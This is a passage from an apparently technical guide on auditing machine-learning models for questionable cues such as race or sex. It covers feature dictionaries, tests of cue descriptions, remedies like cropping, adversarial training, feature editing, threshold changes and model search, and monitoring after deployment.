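### Reading the model's internal features

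A feature dictionary looks for cues inside the model, without a list of suspects. It breaks the model's internal features into a larger set of patterns, only a few of which appear in any one example:

internal features ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a dictionary entry, a fixed pattern across the features, and each a is that entry's strength in the example. Researchers usually learn the entries with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the features while keeping most strengths at zero.

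If the model's final layer simply adds up weighted features, an auditor can calculate exactly how much each entry contributes to the score. The contribution of entry k is

aₖ × (w · dₖ)

where w is the final layer's list of weights and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results.

Suppose a chest X-ray gets a score of 2.0 for fluid around the lungs. One dictionary entry contributes 1.1, and the images where it is strongest all show fluid at the base of the lungs. Another contributes 0.6, and its strongest images all show patients in bed. The remaining entries add 0.1, and the part of the features the dictionary fails to reconstruct adds 0.2. The auditor has found a questionable cue, the patient being in bed, without suspecting it in advance.

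The images that an entry responds to most strongly can still mislead the auditor. An entry that peaks for patients in bed might also respond, more weakly, to any underexposed X-ray. The auditor should therefore look at images from across the entry's whole range before writing a description, then test the description on other images.

Karvonen and Marks, and Tripathy and Buckmann, found features inside language models that were linked to race by comparing names, so they knew what they were looking for. A dictionary could in principle reveal a similar feature that nobody had thought to test, but its entries would still need descriptions.

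Dictionaries became popular because researchers thought that a single neuron, one of the numbers a network computes in a layer, usually mixes unrelated concepts. An auditor can check this for a particular neuron by looking at cases from across its whole range, as with a dictionary entry. If the neuron responds to one thing throughout, the auditor can describe the neuron directly and avoid the dictionary's reconstruction error, though that thing may still be a texture no one has a word for.

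### Testing a description

A good description should let people predict the model's output on cases they haven't seen. To test this, the auditor can show people pairs of real, unaltered cases and ask which one the model scored higher. One group gets the description and the other gets a plausible but false one. Neither group should be told the right answers during the test, because feedback would let them learn the cue without using the description. The 67% accuracy of viewers in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study doesn't meet this standard, because they got feedback and saw altered faces.

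The share of the score's variation that a description captures gives a rough idea of how well people could do. If the described features and the score follow bell curves, the chance of picking the higher-scoring case from a random pair is

½ + arcsin(√share) / π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Known features | Share of the score's variation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and heaviness, in the mugshot study | 6% | 58% |
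| All named features in the mugshot study | 27% | 67% |
| The 19 familiar features in the knee study | 73% | 83% |

These figures assume that people can judge the features as accurately as the averaged ratings measure them. The auditor would need about 600 independent judgements in each group to distinguish 58% from the 50% expected with a useless decoy. Several people's answers about the same pair wouldn't count as independent.

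### Plausible but false descriptions

Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that people may project their own ideas onto a cue when describing it, as they do with the ink blots in a Rorschach test. They therefore had people outside the research team describe the cue and looked for agreement among them. This guards against one researcher's imagination, but viewers who share a stereotype may agree on a wrong description.

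A false description can pass the prediction test. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier gives higher scores to dim photos, and viewers describe the difference as "darker moles". Moles look darker in dim photos, so people who follow this description will often predict the score correctly. To catch the mistake, the auditor can pair dark moles in bright photos with pale moles in dim ones. People who look for darker moles will then do worse than chance. The auditor can also darken only the mole and check whether the score changes.

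The generator can introduce the same kind of error. If most men in its training photos have short hair, it may shorten the hair whenever it makes a face look more masculine. Viewers could then describe the hair even though the model is responding to the jaw.

### What no description captures

The named features left 73% of the variation in the mugshot network's score unexplained. Some of that could be noise unrelated to judges, but much of it isn't. Without controls, a one-point rise in the predicted chance of detention went with a 0.70-point rise in the actual rate. With controls for all the named features, including grooming and heaviness, the rise was still 0.58 points.

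Repeating the procedure could reveal more features, but each round requires defendants matched on every feature found so far, and good matches become harder to find. The procedure also misses features that the generator hasn't learned to draw or that viewers have no concept for. Less of what the knee network detects remains undescribed, but that remainder matters for treatment because it helps to predict pain.

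An auditor can subtract the part of the score that the named features predict and test what remains without having to describe it. The auditor can check whether this remainder differs between groups, whether it predicts the outcome within each group, and whether it still does so at new sites. An auditor who reports that a model relies on grooming should also report that grooming accounts for only 2.5% of the variation in its score.

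## Keeping, removing or refusing the cue

An organisation whose audit turns up a questionable cue has six options, and it can combine several of them.

| Option | What it needs | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cue | Evidence that the cue meets the outside standard | Repeated checks for as long as the model is in use | The cue stops predicting within a group or at a new site |
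| Cut it from the input | A cue that stays in one place | Any useful information nearby | The model finds a substitute |
| Suppress it in training or inside the model | Group labels, and the right to retrain or edit the model | Some accuracy, or less reliable probabilities | The disparity returns at a new site or with a new prompt |
| Adjust the threshold | Accurate outcome records and, for separate thresholds, each person's group | Legal risk | One kind of error shrinks while another grows |
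| Choose another model | Many candidates, and fresh data to test the winner | Computing time and perhaps some accuracy | The smaller disparity disappears on new cases |
| Don't deploy | A comparison with the process the model would replace | Whatever good the model would have done | The existing process turns out to be worse |

### Keeping it

Anyone who justifies keeping a cue should name it or, if nobody can, describe how it behaves and list the tests it passed. They should also state what evidence would reverse the decision. For the knee network, a hospital might cite the published tests and commit to dropping the score if it stops predicting pain within each racial group of its own patients.

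Sometimes the model should respond to the protected attribute itself. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would overestimate men's risk. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recommends matching a model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect. That effect is harder to match for race, which may affect disease only indirectly, such as through income, and by amounts that vary from place to place.

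### Cutting it from the input

An auditor can paint over a metal token or delete a college's name. Race is much harder to cut from a chest X-ray because its signs are spread across the image. Sutariya and Petersen tried three ways of preparing the images. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping keeps a rectangle that contains the lungs, and a technique called CLAHE evens out local contrast. They trained models on X-rays from Boston, five times for each method, and tested them in Boston and at Stanford:

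| Method | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUROC, Boston | Diagnostic AUROC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which barely affected diagnosis but lowered the race figure by only 0.03 at Stanford and not at all in Boston. Masking lowered the race figure more at Stanford but made diagnosis there clearly worse. Cropping also hardly changed the average racial gap in diagnostic AUROC, which fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

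Even the 0.03 may overstate what cropping removed. The researchers used the Stanford images only for testing, so their probe had learned to recognise race from Boston images. A lower score at Stanford could mean that the signs of race learned in Boston carry over less well, and a probe trained on Stanford images might still find plenty of information about race. However, the ordinary model already encoded race weakly, so cropping had little to remove. Cropping takes almost no effort and is worth trying, but an auditor shouldn't accept it as proof that the cue has gone.

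### Suppressing it in training

Developers can instead use adversarial training to make the attribute harder to recover from the model's features, as Brown and colleagues did with age. Other methods leave the features unchanged and give more weight to the groups on which the model performs worst.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared such methods in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the models missed disease in different groups.

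Models that encoded an attribute more strongly were also less fair. The published correlations range from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and wrongly calling a patient healthy. These correlations don't prove that encoding caused the unfairness, because a training method that hides age may change other things too, and some groups may have more severe illness than others.

Within the Boston data, the rates at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training and one of the reweighting methods could close this gap with little change in AUROC. But among models that decide whether an X-ray shows no disease, the fairer ones had larger differences between groups in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. For example, a predicted risk of 30%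 might correspond to an actual risk of 25% in one group and 40% in another.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston weren't reliably fairer elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness across age groups in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation for fairness across groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

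A hospital choosing a model usually has no data from the other places that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing a model from its Boston results alone, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute led to fairer results elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best. The p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, exaggerate the certainty of this result because they appear to compare 1,000 resampled averages, and resampling doesn't add hospitals. The average over 42 combinations is still useful evidence, though it doesn't guarantee the result for any one hospital.

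The finding makes sense if some models look fair because two errors cancel. Suppose one hospital X-rays most older patients in bed, which lowers their scores, and the model has learned to add the same amount back for age. Its error rates there are equal across age groups. At a hospital where everyone stands, the model still adds points for age, so healthy older patients get too many false alarms. A model that never encoded age can't make this mistake.

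Retraining a whole network is expensive, so Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced only the final layer of a chest X-ray model with a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This meant fitting about 20,000 numbers instead of 8 million. They illustrate the benefit with the share of women with fluid around the lungs whom the model missed:

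| | White women | Asian women | Black women | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

The gap was already small, and it narrowed partly because the model missed slightly more Asian women. Across four conditions, combining the new final layer with extra training cases where the model's predictions were uncertain reduced the gaps most, and these reductions also appeared at a second hospital. But the underlying features stay the same and still encode race and sex. Mottez and colleagues acknowledge that changing the last layer may not be enough, and the results from Yang and colleagues are a reason to test such a model carefully at each new site.

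### Editing the model's internal features

Developers can also remove a cue while the model runs, without retraining it. Karvonen and Marks did this in the language models they had tested on résumés. They first found a direction in each layer's features that separated names associated with Black and white people, and another for sex. They then changed the features at every layer and every piece of text:

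new features = old features − (p − m) × u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, p is how far the old features lie along it, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, every résumé moves to 2 along that direction and stays where it was in all directions perpendicular to it.

In four open models, setting the position to the midpoint usually cut the gap in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to under 1, and always to under 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Setting the position to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

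An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its features. The method needs examples of each group to find a direction, and Karvonen and Marks tried only two races and two sexes. It removes only what lies along a straight line, so other traces can remain, as they did in Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray models. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias and worked poorly with new prompts. The employer should therefore repeat the matched-input test with its own prompt after the edit.

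### Moving the threshold

If a cue only shifts one group's scores and the outcome records are accurate, a separate threshold for that group can equalise the error rates, but it leaves the cue in the model.

Using different thresholds for different groups is also legally risky. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden US employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, a threshold that depends on an applicant's race would be disparate treatment, which Cooley notes is still illegal. Separate thresholds for men and women are more familiar in medicine, though thresholds based on race would be more contentious there.

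Changing the threshold for everyone avoids treating groups differently, but it may only replace one disparity with another. In the earlier example of two groups with shifted scores, raising the common threshold from 1 to 1.5 would narrow the gap in false positive rates from 15 percentage points to 9 but widen the gap in sensitivity from 9 to 15.

### Choosing another model

Training usually begins with random weights, and different starting weights can produce equally accurate models that rely on different cues. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when its data and accuracy tests give no reason to prefer one such model over another.

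In one of their examples, they trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 US veterans, using three network designs and five random starts for each. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that aren't needed for the diagnosis. The timing of a test and the other tests ordered with it partly reflect hospital routine and how worried the doctors are, and another hospital may work differently. Every model's accuracy depended on these details, to widely varying degrees. After these changes, two models that differed only in their random start reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

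They found the same with stereotypes about occupations. A hundred versions of a language model were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. But the correlation between the gender they associated with each job and the share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate versions were barely more likely to have strong associations, so accuracy didn't require the stereotype.

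A developer can train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and look for one with a smaller disparity. This is a practical way to find what US law calls a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one is much harder for an applicant who sues, because straightforward searches require the trained model or much of its training data (*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025).

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much such a search achieves. They predicted which people earn more than $50,000, retrained each type of model on 100 random samples of the data, and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate evaluation set. They then tested it on new data:

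| Type of model | Change in the gap between groups | Change in usefulness | Searches that picked the truly least unequal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest | −1.0 point | +1.2 | 37% |

Usefulness here is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. The search made the random forest, the most useful of the three model types, slightly fairer and slightly more useful. In a much smaller set of German credit records, the search did not significantly reduce the gap.

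A search could go on forever, so Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when a developer may reasonably stop:

value of each point of disparity removed × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of one more model

The developer doesn't know the expected reduction, but can calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. A company could show that limit to a court as evidence that it had searched properly. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the gap between groups often varied by about 20 points among retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the larger datasets that lenders use. The models they tested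 were small and cost a tiny fraction of a cent each to train, but training one large image network can cost more than their whole experiment.

Suppose an employer is choosing among four hiring models and tests them on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It decided beforehand to accept an AUROC within 0.01 of the best and to rule out any model that gives people lower scores for attending a women's college.

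| Model | AUROC | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio | Effect of a women's college on the interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.740 | 50% | 36% | 0.72 | −6 points |
| B | 0.735 | 48% | 42% | 0.88 | −5 points |
| C | 0.735 | 49% | 41% | 0.84 | None found |
| D | 0.700 | 45% | 45% | 1.00 | None found |

The employer should choose C. D isn't accurate enough. B has the best ratio of the rest, but it still penalises women's colleges and must favour women through some other cue, which would be of little help to a Wellesley graduate. B's apparent advantage over C may also be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.79 to 0.96 for B and 0.76 to 0.92 for C.

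The employer should then test C on applicants it didn't use in the search, because the best result in any such comparison is probably due in part to a little luck. Laufer and colleagues also show why good results on old data aren't enough. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of records and has no disparity on another, by treating every past case as an exception.

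This approach carries less legal risk than separate thresholds because the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone and never receives their sex. Some risk remains because the developer uses sex to compare the candidate models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes another objection, that the choice is arbitrary for someone whom C rejects but an equally accurate model would have accepted. This is true, but keeping A would be just as arbitrary, and the developer at least has a stated reason for choosing C.

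### Using only models people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid hidden cues by choosing a different kind of model. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues for models that a person can follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules. An explanation added to a complicated model afterwards must sometimes be wrong, since one that always matched the model would be just as complicated. Rudin also argues that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones on tables of meaningful data. The work on retrained models supports this, because if a task has many equally accurate solutions, there's a reasonable chance that one of them is simple.

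Rudin's example is a set of three rules that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. One of the rules predicts rearrest for any man aged 18 to 20. This rule uses sex and age openly, so defendants can at least see it and object. A rule that is easy to read isn't necessarily legitimate, but people can debate its legitimacy much more easily.

The knee study is the best argument against a complete ban on models nobody can understand, because such a ban would have discarded a cue that helps patients whom the radiologists' grade served badly. Rudin's proposed rule is narrower and would forbid such a model only when an interpretable one performs as well. That rule might allow the knee network, because the features radiologists already score don't capture everything the network uses to predict pain.

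Rudin's rule is a good default for lending and for hiring from structured applications, as long as the developer compares the models within each group. If a simple model is 8 points less accurate than a complex one for a tenth of patients and equally accurate for everyone else, its overall accuracy is only 0.8 points lower, so the two models would look almost equivalent without that comparison.

### Refusing to deploy

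An organisation should refuse a model when the outside standard rules out the input itself. Software that predicts careers from faces is one example, because removing the illegitimate cue would leave nothing to use. The organisation should also refuse a model when the remedies fail, or when it lacks the data or access to check whether they worked.

Refusing to use a model also affects people, because someone or something else will make the decisions instead. Before rejecting an imperfect screening model, an employer should run the same matched-input test on its recruiters, and a hospital should compare missed diagnoses with and without the software. A hospital could also refuse a model only in part, using it for the scanners and patients on which it passed the audit and sending all other images straight to a radiologist.

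### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passed its audit can fail later even if it hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues tested a model from Stanford in Boston. At Stanford, it had wrongly called sick men and women healthy at nearly the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Measuring the change separately for each group shows where to look for the cause. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require developers to validate medical AI at outside hospitals, and they call for continuous monitoring of overall and group performance wherever a hospital uses such a model.

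| Measurement to repeat | When the organisation can do it | When to reopen the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection or alarm rates by group | At once | The ratio leaves a range fixed in advance |
| Error rates and calibration by group | When outcomes arrive | A gap grows by more than chance would explain |
| Whether the score predicts the outcome within each group | When outcomes arrive | The relationship weakens in any group |
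| Matched-input tests | At any time | A cue that the remedy removed affects decisions again |
| Probes for group and site | After each retraining | The model encodes either more strongly than before |
| Scanners, types of job and other conditions of use | At once | A condition appears that the audit didn't cover |

Selection rates are the easiest figures to track, but they don't show whether the decisions are right. Laufer and colleagues point out that loan outcomes can take years to arrive and that lenders learn them only for the people they approved. A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold. A hospital can have radiologists reread a random sample of the images its model cleared, without seeing the model's answer. These independent readings matter even more if the developer later retrains the model on the hospital's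 records, since doctors who followed the model will have copied its mistakes into those records.

Repeated checks need the same kind of correction as tests of many cues. With monthly tests, a significance threshold of 0.4% keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 5%, but detecting a real change then takes more cases.

A new site, prompt or threshold should reopen the audit regardless of the figures, and so should any retraining, even on the same data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a test result applies to the particular trained model and not to the method that produced it, so a vendor can't rely on last year's audit for this year's version. The audit should also reopen if someone manages to describe a cue that nobody could describe before. Researchers might discover, for instance, that the knee network responds to early bone damage, which would strengthen the case for keeping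 the cue, or to the way technicians position certain patients, which would weaken that case.
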